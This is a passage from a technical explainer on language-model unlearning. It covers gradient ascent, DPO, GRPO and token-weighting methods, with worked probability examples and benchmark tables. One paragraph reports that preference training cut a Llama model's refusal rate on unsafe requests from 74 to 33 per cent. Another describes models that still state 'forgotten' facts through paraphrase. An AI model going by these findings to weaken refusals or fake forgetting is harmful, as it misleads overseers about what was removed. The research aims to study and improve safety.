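| Madrid | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 × 1.051 = 0.053 | 0.03 |
| the | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.05 × 0.387 = 0.019 | 0.01 |

The shares add up to 1.570, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "Lisbon" gained almost 0.10 in probability, but "the" lost less than 0.04. The rest came from "Porto" and "Madrid", which lost probability even though the step raised their logits. It raised the logit of "Lisbon" by more, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

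Penalising "Lisbon" instead changes the logits by −0.40, +0.30, +0.05 and +0.05. The shares become 0.402, 0.405, 0.053 and 0.053, and dividing them by their sum, 0.912, gives new probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. This time every unpenalised token gains, although about nine tenths of what "Lisbon" lost goes to "Porto".

If training continues, the mild case turns into the harsh one. "Madrid" and "the" also lose probability from the second step against "Lisbon" onwards. After five steps, "Porto" has 98 per cent of the probability, and "Madrid" and "the" have less than 1 per cent each. An unlearning run usually starts in the mild case, because the model has memorised the forget text and assigns its tokens high probability. The squeezing is worst later, when gradient ascent continues to penalise the target after the model has forgotten it.

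### What the proof covers

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives an intuitive explanation. A softmax probability is a fraction, so it can fall because the numerator shrinks or because the denominator grows. The exponential function gets steeper as its input increases, so the quickest way to enlarge the denominator is to raise the largest logit. When a penalised token's numerator is already tiny, it can't shrink much further, and most of the visible change is in the probabilities of other tokens.

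Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a softmax classifier with fixed input features, where only the output weights change and the penalty is the only training signal. They prove that the penalised label's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other label always rises. Their main text also lists as a guarantee that this other label takes most of the freed probability, but the proof doesn't establish that. They also prove a counterexample, which is that if all labels start out equally likely, the others share the gain equally.

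They describe the rest as trends: likely labels tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, a more peaked distribution squeezes harder, and so does a penalty on a less likely label. For very small steps taken directly on the logits, all three follow from one inequality. When the step penalises token $y$, an unpenalised token $i$ gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y.$$

The threshold on the right-hand side is higher when a few tokens hold most of the probability, which makes the sum of squares large, and when $p_y$ is small, because less is subtracted from that sum. When the step penalises "the", the threshold is 0.455 − 0.05 = 0.405, so "Porto", at 0.30, loses probability. When the step penalises "Lisbon", the threshold is negative and every other token gains probability.

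Ren and Sutherland made the same comparison on a classifier with 50 labels. When the starting distribution was flat, the freed probability spread evenly. They then used a distribution concentrated on labels 5 to 11. Penalising label 11, the most likely, moved its probability to three other likely labels and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalising label 42, which had a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵, raised label 11 sharply and lowered every other label, including the three that had gained before. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 labels, though they suspect that the larger classifier also took larger effective steps.

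A language model's logits share weights. According to Ren, squeezing on one prompt spreads to another in proportion to how severe the squeezing is and how similarly the model processes the two prompts. An ordinary sentence that resembles a forget text could therefore lose probability on words that appear nowhere in the forget set. The popular explanation leaves out this route to general damage. A method that penalised only "Lisbon" and spared "grew", "up" and "in" would still redistribute probability, unless it used a loss designed to avoid that, such as the logit-based one discussed later.

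### When preferred answers become less likely

The squeezing effect first drew attention in direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO descends. Its loss for one pair of answers to the same prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^{+} - \Delta^{-})\big),$$

where $\Delta^{+}$ and $\Delta^{-}$ are the changes in the log-probability of the preferred and the rejected answer since training began, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Only the gap counts. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 30, the loss improves, although the model has become less likely to give either.

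Ren and Sutherland observed this in practice when they trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models, using 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. For 500 prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answer, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and random English sentences. During DPO, nearly all of these log-probabilities fell, including those of the preferred answers. To find where the probability went, they fed in the preferred answer token by token and recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position. In the run they illustrate, the sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

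Squeezing predicts a sharper distribution, but many kinds of training sharpen a model, so an intervention gives better evidence. Before running DPO on Qwen1.5-1.8B, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one copy on only the preferred answers and another on both preferred and rejected answers, so that the second copy gave the rejected answers a high probability when DPO began. During DPO, the probability of other answers fell more slowly in the second copy than in the first, and its top-ranked tokens ended with less probability. Both copies also answered about 1,000 test questions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the second copy won 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO and 69 per cent after four passes. With Claude 3 Haiku as judge, it won 47 and 60 per cent.

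They also suggest that squeezing explains repetitive output. If one continuation dominates at every position, a model can easily get stuck in a loop, repeating the same phrase. After DPO, both copies gave some repetitive answers, the second less often than the first. This fits the strings of a single repeated word that gradient ascent produces, but they measured only how often repetition occurred and did not trace any particular loop to its cause.

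The arithmetic of the four-token example can't fully explain what happens in DPO. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes cancel on every other logit, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. The update then raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. If logits could move independently, the preferred token's probability would have to rise. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that it can still collapse. They gave models a statement to agree or disagree with in one token, fine-tuned them briefly on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

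| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Some of these shifts are harmless changes of spelling, but others reverse the meaning. Razin and colleagues attribute them to the geometry of the output layer, where each token has a vector and its logit measures how well the model's internal state lines up with that vector. For example, on a single axis of negation, "No" might sit at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal state by the difference between them, 1 − 2 = −1. The logit of "Never" then falls by 2 and the logit of "No" by 1, which widens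 the gap between them as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, so "Yes" becomes more likely.

This shift in probability can also undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal states prevented this, and worked better than adding an ordinary training term on the preferred answers. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, points to a related problem when both answers in a pair are good, for example with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. Lan's variant of DPO uses such reward estimates to reweight the push against the rejected answer.

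Gradient ascent for unlearning has no preferred answer to offset any of the penalty, so the squeezing effect applies in full. The geometry of the output layer can shift probability further.

### Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models in a similar way. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to a question and a checker marks each right or wrong. The update raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. For a wrong answer, the update is gradient ascent scaled by a weight, so the four-token arithmetic applies.

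Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing limits what such training can discover. They measure this with Pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and tested it every 100 steps on a 2025 olympiad-style exam. Pass@128 did not rise steadily in any of the three runs. Their remedy alternates GRPO with phases that train the model to imitate a sample of its own earlier answers, favouring the unlikely ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method scored 63.33 on one benchmark, 10 points above plain GRPO.

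The diagnosis is plausible, but these results don't rule out another cause. Rewarding right answers also concentrates probability, which could produce the same plateau. The scores of 63.33 and 53.33 match 19 and 16 problems solved out of 30, so the gain may be only three problems.

In GRPO, Ren found an effect similar to the DPO result: the penalty on wrong answers can hold back the right ones. A wrong solution often shares steps with a correct one, so penalising all its tokens alike lowers the probability of both. He describes a method that identifies which tokens in wrong answers training shouldn't penalise, and it improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

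Methods with negative updates still work well overall. In Ren and Sutherland's tests, a model trained with four passes of ordinary DPO beat the fine-tuned model it started from in 67 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64 per cent of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text. The table gives each method's caption quality score and accuracy on two broad exams.

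| Training method | Captions (COCO) | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Good answers only | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| GRPO | 138.2 | 72.8 | 86.9 |
| DPO with a cooled penalty | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

GRPO, which penalises bad answers, did better than training on good answers alone, while plain DPO did worse on both exams. GRPO also rewards good answers, so we can't attribute its better results to the penalty alone. But those results do show that a penalty doesn't have to ruin a model.

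GRPO differs from unlearning mainly in where the penalised text comes from. In GRPO the model has just written the wrong answer, so most of its tokens were fairly likely, as in the mild case where the step penalised "Lisbon". Fresh sampling also means that training seldom penalises a mistake once it becomes rare. A model writes a wrong token with probability $p$, and the push on its logit is then $1 - p$, so the average push is $p(1 - p)$. At a probability of 0.01 that is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for a token in a fixed forget set, which training penalises on every pass, however unlikely it has become.

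This protection is incomplete because a sampled answer can still contain unlikely tokens, and Huo and colleagues attribute most of the squeezing to wrong answers with very low probability. The right answers in each group also protect against squeezing, because their upward push partly offsets the downward push where the contexts are similar.

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers and lacks the sampling brake. Zhang, Cai and colleagues mostly use rejected answers that the model wrote itself, and they add an explicit brake, multiplying $\Delta^{-}$ by

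$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes. With a threshold of −3 and $\tau$ of 0.5, an answer averaging −1 keeps 98 per cent of its penalty and an answer averaging −5 keeps 2 per cent. This is the cooled penalty in the last row of the table. The method also starts with a gentler fine-tuning stage, but their ablations attribute most of the improvement to the weight.

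### Knowledge that moves into a paraphrase

Redistribution can also make unlearning fail. A model can make "Odile Marrek grew up in Lisbon" very unlikely just by starting its answer with a different word, such as "She" or "Lisbon", and still state the fact in a sentence that training never penalised.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this spurious unlearning. They used NPO to make a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 20 of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then asked which language one of them wrote in. The model had originally learned a longer sentence giving the answer as English, and it now replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score for the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, so by both metrics the unlearning had succeeded.

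English is an easy guess, so that one reply is weak evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a broader test. They had the original model generate many alternative answers, sorted them by probability, and asked a language model to rate how close each was in meaning to the true answer. The most probable fifth scored highest. Replies from the NPO model scored only slightly lower than that group, and considerably higher than replies from a model retrained without the forget set. The retrained model can guess too, so guessing doesn't explain why the NPO model scored higher.

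They also tracked the probabilities during training and found that, under both gradient ascent and NPO, the likely alternatives at first became more probable as the target became less probable. Under gradient ascent, the model then collapsed and the alternatives became less probable too, whereas under NPO they stayed probable. NPO pushes less hard against the target as its probability falls, which protects the model from collapse but also seems to leave paraphrases of the target intact.

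*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar sequence as a seesaw. In a Llama 2 model, NPO moved the second-ranked token into first place, where it could still reveal sensitive content, while the harsher gradient ascent ended with probability spread over random tokens. In a Gemma model, whose predictions had a single peak, the probability spread out without an intermediate stage. The Gemma result fits Ren and Sutherland's equal case, because the remaining tokens are about equally unlikely once the peak is gone. The random spread in Llama 2 is harder to explain by squeezing, which predicts one dominant token. A possible reason is that gradient ascent on a whole forget set penalises many tokens through shared weights, so a token that takes over in one sentence may be penalised in another.

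Shankar and colleagues distinguish true forgetting from behavioural suppression, in which a model only stops expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts. They think current benchmarks detect suppression well. A reply that rewords the fact still expresses it, so it doesn't even qualify as suppression, yet it passed on the overlap score.

Li, Wang and colleagues propose also penalising the tokens the model would produce instead. One version spreads part of the penalty at each position over the model's current top-ranked tokens. The other samples confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. The probability removed still moves to other tokens. In the four-token example, suppose half the penalty falls on "Lisbon" and the other half is split between the top two tokens in proportion to their probabilities. One step then takes "Lisbon" from 0.60 to 0.51 and "Porto" from 0.30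 to 0.37. Both changes are smaller than under plain gradient ascent.

In their experiments, which all used a retain loss, both versions steadily lowered the probability of likely alternatives along with that of the target. The gains on automatic scores were modest. On the 20-author task with the smallest model, a combined score for forgetting and general ability rose from 0.58 with NPO to 0.61 with the sampled answers, compared with 0.64 for retraining. The difference was larger on WMDP. Both methods brought a Zephyr model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions close to chance, but MMLU fell from 58 to 44 per cent with NPO and only to 54 per cent with the sampled answers. RMU, which changes internal activations and doesn't penalise tokens, kept MMLU at 55 per cent, with biology accuracy slightly higher than under the other two methods, at 29 per cent.

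## Which words in a forget text should be penalised, and how can they be found?

Most of a forget text is ordinary English. In *Selective Forgetting*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked two people to mark the privacy-sensitive parts of 50 passages, and they marked only 3.1 per cent of the text on average. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must forget the title of Stephen King's first published novel, where "Carrie" is the only word in "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie" that reveals the title.

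The argument for penalising only some tokens starts from this mixture. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call tokens like "Carrie" forget-specific and call the rest structural, meaning that a fluent model would often produce them without having seen the forget text. Structural tokens also occur throughout ordinary writing. Penalising them removes no secret, because a model that finds "in" unlikely after "grew up" can still state that Odile Marrek's home town was Lisbon. It does cost fluency, since sentences about anybody's childhood need the same "in". The remedy is to give each token its own weight $w_t$ in the forget loss:

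$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Gradient ascent gives every token a weight of 1. A perfect selector would keep the weight at 1 for forget-specific tokens and set it to 0 for structural ones.

There is some direct evidence that penalising ordinary text does harm. To simulate a hostile user who hides general knowledge inside a deletion request, Wang, Zeng and colleagues added common facts, such as the sentence "Trump is the 45th president of the United States", to every forget text. After gradient ascent on the whole texts, a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters could no longer finish that sentence and produced an unrelated headline about voters. A copy trained only on selected spans still finished it correctly. This is an extreme case, because the same sentence appeared in every text, whereas function words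 appear in much more varied contexts.

### Do all tokens receive the same pressure?

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, write that punctuation and articles receive the same optimisation pressure as the tokens that carry knowledge. The statement is common in this literature. It is true of the coefficient in the loss but, by the $1 - p$ rule, not of the gradient. Suppose someone asks where Odile Marrek grew up, and the forget text answers with the full sentence:

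| Token | Type | Probability before unlearning | First push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odile | Structural (repeats the question) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Marrek | Structural (repeats the question) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| grew | Structural | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| up | Structural | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| in | Structural | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lisbon | Forget-specific | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| . | Structural | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The probabilities are invented. With these values, "Lisbon" gets 24 times the push of "in", but the six structural tokens together get 0.21, nearly as much as "Lisbon" alone. If the request were to forget that Odile Marrek exists, her name would also be forget-specific.

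The advantage of the common word doesn't last. If "in" starts at 99 per cent with a single rival token, and reversed steps of size 1 are applied directly to the logits, it still has 98.8 per cent after seven steps, which were enough to bring "Lisbon" below 1 per cent in the four-token example. It takes about 47 steps to fall to 90 per cent, then about six more to fall below 50, and three more to reach 1 per cent. In a real model, "in" could lose probability sooner, because the steps against "Lisbon" change weights that "in" depends on.

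The initial difference in pressure between tokens also depends on how well the model has memorised the secret. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured an average probability of 0.957 on the informative tokens of TOFU's 20-author forget set, using a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The average first push on those tokens is therefore only about 0.04. On a heavily memorised benchmark, names and function words get similarly weak pushes at first, so the popular statement is more accurate than it would be for a half-remembered fact.

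### Marking the sensitive spans

The most direct way to find the words to penalise is to have an annotator mark the secret. Wang, Zeng and colleagues' method, SEUL, applies gradient ascent only to marked spans and leaves the rest of the text out of the loss. In one version, ChatGPT marks the spans after seeing a few examples. It then scores each span from 0 to 2 without seeing the surrounding passage, and spans that score 0 are dropped. Another version needs no annotator. It selects tokens whose log-probability under the original model is below average, on the assumption that private details are rarer than common knowledge, and also includes the tokens in small gaps between them.

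Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the version that needs less computation for their main comparison. They trained each of five models to forget 32 passages of 200 tokens, with no retain loss, and stopped once memorisation fell below a fixed threshold. The table gives perplexity on four sets of dialogues. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Before unlearning | Penalty on whole passages | Penalty on selected spans |
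|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6 | 539.1 | 179.8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 26.0 | 32.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.3 | 30.1 | 26.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.1 | 19.8 | 17.0 |

Selection reduced the damage in every model, by about three quarters in the smallest and by a quarter in Mistral. Accuracy on eight multiple-choice and reasoning tasks changed less. In Llama 2, it fell from 56.9 per cent to 52.1 with the full penalty and to 53.6 with the selective one. These runs used no retain loss, which could also have limited the damage, so they are among the clearer evidence that penalising ordinary words does harm. They also show that a good deal of harm remains when most of that penalty is removed.

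Some of the remaining harm may come from penalising the wrong words. In the 50 passages that people had also annotated, the simple rule marked 13.7 per cent of the text, ChatGPT marked 9.5 per cent and people marked only 3.1 per cent. More than three quarters of what the rule penalised was therefore text that people had not marked. When the smallest model trained on ChatGPT's spans instead, its perplexity rose only to 102.4, compared with 179.8 under the simple rule. However, it also needed fewer passes through the data, 13 instead of 16, which would have limited the damage in any case.

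### Comparing two assistant models

A second family of selectors looks for tokens that only someone who had read the forget set could predict. In Selective Unlearning, the method that Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) present in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, one assistant model learns from all the data and another only from the retain set. The method selects a token when their probabilities differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

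$$\left|\,p^{\text{full}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - p^{\text{retain}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\right| > \gamma.$$

If the first assistant gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.03, the gap of 0.92 exceeds a threshold of 0.8. The probabilities for "in" might be 0.99 and 0.98, a gap of only 0.01, which falls below the threshold. Wan and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 after trying several. They built some assistants by fine-tuning copies of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and others as n-gram models, which predict a token from counts of short word sequences and take up only about 20 megabytes.

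The method also penalises the two tokens on each side of every selected token, which makes it less selective than its criterion. In the running example, it penalises "up", "in" and the full stop because they are near "Lisbon", even though the criterion doesn't select them. Wan and colleagues included neighbouring tokens because this helped to remove the whole phrase around a selected token.

They also train on all the retain data, so the fair comparison is with gradient ascent plus the same retain training. The MUSE rows below use news articles. The TOFU rows give the benchmark's score for how strongly a model prefers right answers to wrong ones, where higher is better.

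| Test | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent with retain training | Selective, n-gram assistants | Selective, Mistral assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, questions on forget articles | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MUSE, questions on retained articles | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| TOFU, retained authors | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| TOFU, real authors | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| TOFU, world facts | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

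On MUSE, gradient ascent alone scored 0.00 on retained articles. Retain training raised that to 0.17, and token selection added another 0.03 at most. On TOFU, selection helped with the retained authors but lowered both scores for real-world knowledge. Unselective training had raised those two scores above their starting values, so they may not measure general ability well.

Results on MMLU, a broader exam, are more discouraging. After unlearning the news articles, the best selective model scored 26 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent. Its answers also broke down in the penalised contexts. Asked for a percentage from a forgotten article, the model with n-gram assistants answered with a digit and then a string of "said" and web-formatting code. On TOFU, it answered a question about a forgotten author with a row of the letter S. These answers lost their grammar as well as the forgotten information,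 even though the method had left many of the ordinary words unpenalised.

### Penalising the uncertain positions

Training assistants is expensive, so Koh and colleagues read the selection off the model itself. Their Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW) starts from the idea that after "grew up", little besides "in" can follow, while after "grew up in" many places can. Entropy measures this spread. If $H_t$ is the entropy of the prediction at position $t$ in an answer of $n$ tokens, the weight is

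$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v), \qquad w_t = \frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} H_s}.$$

The weights add up to $n$, as they do under uniform weighting, where every token has a weight of 1, so the method redistributes the penalty without changing its total. In the example sentence, the four-token distribution for "Lisbon" has an entropy of 0.80. Suppose that at every other position, all the remaining probability lies on one rival token. Then "in" has an entropy of 0.06, and the weights are about 3.4 for "Lisbon" and 0.24 for "in". When the weights are multiplied by $1 - p$, "Lisbon" receives about four fifths of the total push, up from just over half under uniform weighting. But the weight on "grew", which has a probability of 90 per cent, also rises, to 1.4, because the model gave some probability to "was raised" as an alternative to "grew up".

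Koh and colleagues compared ETW with other methods, using retain training for all of them and tuning the balance between forgetting and retaining separately for each. The table shows results for removing 20 TOFU authors from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Forget quality is converted back from logarithms to the usual p-value.

| Method | Which tokens it penalises most | Forget quality | Loss of utility |
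|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No preference | 0.002 | 4.3% |
| NPO | No preference within an answer | 0.09 | 6.6% |
| Weighted gradient ascent | Likely tokens | 0.005 | 5.4% |
| Noun mask | Nouns only | 0.002 | 3.5% |
| Named-entity mask | Names of people, places and the like | 0.00000001 | 3.9% |
| ETW | Uncertain positions | 0.32 | 3.5% |

ETW was clearly better at forgetting than plain gradient ascent, but it preserved less than one percentage point more utility. When the same model had to forget ten authors, utility fell by 8.3 and 9.7 per cent respectively. This matters for the popular explanation of collapse, because gradient ascent on every token reduced utility by a few per cent when it was combined with a retain loss and a small enough weight on the forget loss. Most of the damage that selectors are meant to prevent did not occur even without them.

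ETW also lowered the average probability of the informative tokens to 0.415, the same as in a model retrained without the 20 authors, while gradient ascent left it at 0.578. ETW's advantage was smaller with the older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its forget quality was 0.01, below the usual threshold of 0.05, while NPO's was 0.47, though NPO lost 6.3 per cent of utility and ETW only 1.8 per cent.

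On WMDP, Koh and colleagues chose settings that reduced every method's MMLU accuracy from 45 per cent to roughly 35. At those settings, ETW's accuracy on hazardous biology was 36.5 per cent, compared with 39.8 for gradient ascent, and the two tied on cyber questions. The named-entity mask, one of the worst methods on TOFU, matched ETW on biology and beat it on cyber. Terminology may make hazardous knowledge in technical prose easier to locate than a fictional author's genre.

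Koh and colleagues checked the entropy weights at three points in their training runs and found that the pattern barely changed. This is unexpected, because gradient ascent should make the model less certain about function words, and entropy weighting would then penalise those words more.

### Hiding the subject of the question

Wu and Zhou test a token's dependence on the target knowledge by taking away the cue. Their method, TokenUnlearn, masks every noun in the question and measures how far each answer token's log-probability moves:

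$$\Delta_t = \left|\log p(y_t \mid \text{question}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{masked question}, y_{<t})\right|.$$

In the answer "She grew up in Lisbon", suppose the model assigns "Lisbon" a probability of 76 per cent when the person's name is visible. With the name masked, the model can only guess a city, and if the probability of "Lisbon" drops to 2 per cent, the shift in log-probability is 3.6. The shift for "in" is close to zero. Each token's final score is 0.7 times this shift plus 0.3 times the entropy, after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each text. The stricter version of the method penalises only the highest-scoring fifth of tokens, while a softer version spreads the penalty across tokens in proportion to an exponential of the score.

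This score can favour the wrong token when the answer is a full sentence. In "Odile Marrek grew up in Lisbon.", the model can still read the name in its own answer when it predicts the city, so masking the question hardly affects "Lisbon" but makes "Odile" unpredictable. If the method penalises a fifth of the seven tokens, or about one, it could choose the name and miss the city.

Even so, the reported results are consistent. The next table gives results for the strict version on Llama 2 7B, which was trained to forget 20 TOFU authors. Each method used a KL retain term. Higher extraction strength is better on retained text and worse on forget text.

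| Method | Utility | Extraction strength, retained text | Extraction strength, forget text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gradient ascent, all tokens | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent, top fifth | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| NPO, all tokens | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| NPO, top fifth | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, all tokens | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
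| Weighted gradient ascent, top fifth | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Penalising fewer tokens reduces the total penalty, which alone could explain why the models kept more of the retained text, but not why they also forgot more. The choice of tokens therefore seems to matter. The benefit was largest for gradient ascent and NPO, and much smaller for weighted gradient ascent, which already reduces the penalty on each token as its probability falls. When Wu and Zhou varied the share of tokens selected, penalising a tenth removed too little, and penalising three fifths gave nearly the same results as penalising them all.

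On WMDP, the same change restored less general ability. Gradient ascent lowered the MMLU score of a Llama 2 chat model from 57.9 to 51.6 per cent, and selection raised it only to 52.3. With Qwen3-8B, selection recovered 2.4 of the 10.1 points lost.

Wu and Zhou also offer a proof that selection improves the ratio of useful gradient to noise by a factor of about the number of tokens in the text divided by the number that matter. But the proof assumes that structural tokens contribute nothing to forgetting on average and only interfere with retention. Since that assumption is the argument for selection, the proof shows only how much selection would help if the argument were right.

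### Weighting by importance

In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate two ideas that other methods mix. Weighting by importance emphasises tokens that carry the answer, while weighting by saturation emphasises tokens the model hasn't yet forgotten. To test importance on its own, they labelled the TOFU answers by hand, had four team members review each one, and gave important tokens a fixed weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3.

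They conclude that saturation is the more effective of the two and that a combination does better still. Their results on the first point are mixed, since saturation preserved more retained text in one set of runs and importance preserved slightly more in another. Their labels did reveal a useful regularity, which is that important tokens tend to be the less likely ones in a sentence. SatImp, the method they built on this, therefore needs no labels and uses the weight

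$$w_t = p_t^{\,5}\,(1 - p_t).$$

The first factor shrinks as the model forgets the token, and the second is small for words the model is sure of. The weight is highest at a probability of 0.83. On the 10-author task with Llama 2 7B, SatImp's extraction strength on retained text was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for weighted gradient ascent and 0.58 for NPO. On WMDP, SatImp reduced hazardous biology accuracy to chance, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 32.0 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent after weighted gradient ascent.

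### Where the selectors go wrong

Entropy and low probability are less reliable signs of how informative a word is when the model has memorised the text. Xu and colleagues found that a model's predictions had much lower entropy at the positions of facts it had memorised than at those of invented facts it had never seen. A secret that the model knows perfectly therefore has low entropy, like a function word. If the model gave "Lisbon" a probability of 99.9 per cent, its entropy would be below that of "in", and ETW would protect it from the penalty. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that deeply memorised facts may have low entropy, but they expect the masking score to identify them. SEUL's forget passages came from a collection of texts that models can recite, so its probability-based rule can also miss memorised secrets. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo correctly predicted 82 per cent of the sensitive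 tokens before unlearning.

The two-assistant method avoids this problem but needs a second assistant that has not learned the information to be forgotten. This is easy to arrange when the authors are fictional. With a real book such as *Carrie*, a Mistral model fine-tuned on a retain set would still have learned who wrote it from its original training, so both assistants would predict the title and the method would select nothing. An n-gram model trained from scratch has no such prior knowledge.

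Choosing words by class, such as nouns or named entities, is also unreliable. In Koh and colleagues' examples, the noun and entity masks mark words that only repeat the question, such as "author" and the author's name. A standard named-entity tool covered only 5.3 per cent of the spans that Wang, Zeng and colleagues' annotators had marked, while ChatGPT covered 75.1 per cent. Common words can also be secret. One of the authors to be forgotten in TOFU wrote a book called *The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership: A Blueprint*, so "of" and "A" are part of the answer, and in "she was not convicted", the only secret word may be "not".

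Which facts are secret also depends on the request. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an answer stating that Avery Collins works at Northbridge University and writes in Spanish. Only the employer is secret, but neither entropy nor a pair of assistants could distinguish it from the language, since both facts are specific to the forget set. Even careful human labels are debatable. The hand-made TOFU labels include "draw lessons from" and "diversity", and when Koh and colleagues replaced them with labels from a language model, ETW's ability to pick out the informative tokens fell to little better than chance.

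Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decouple to Forget* that even after the right words are penalised, a model may reconstruct the fact through an alias, a paraphrase or related details, because a fact is not tied to particular tokens. Their method breaks an answer into separate facts, removes the smallest set that would reveal the secret, and trains the model to prefer a rewritten answer without those facts. In the Odile Marrek example, a rewritten answer might say that she grew up in a city.

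Verbatim copying doesn't fit the scheme, because the copyright covers the sequence of words. A line in a novel such as "The door stood open and nobody had noticed" contains no name or date, only ordinary English words. A pair of assistants could still mark the points at which only a reader of the book would guess the next word. Penalising a few of them might be enough to stop recitation, since, as Koh and colleagues note, a small change early in an answer can alter everything after it. But those points could fall on almost any word, and the model would still have memorised the rest of the page.

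The best annotators tend to be other language models. SEUL's more accurate version sends the forget texts to ChatGPT, *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) uses GPT or the much smaller DistilBERT to label words, and Cong and colleagues' method makes two calls to an external model for every forget example. If a company uses an outside service for this, it responds to a deletion request by first disclosing the person's data to another system, which Yüce and colleagues say contradicts the purpose of unlearning. Two-assistant selection keeps the data in-house but creates a new model that has learned it, and the company has to delete that model too.

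## Is it enough to penalise only the right tokens?

Penalising only the informative words in a forget text is not enough to protect a model's general ability. Two research groups tested this by giving existing losses good labels for the words to forget. The labels helped in most runs, but the biggest gains came when the researchers also changed the loss.

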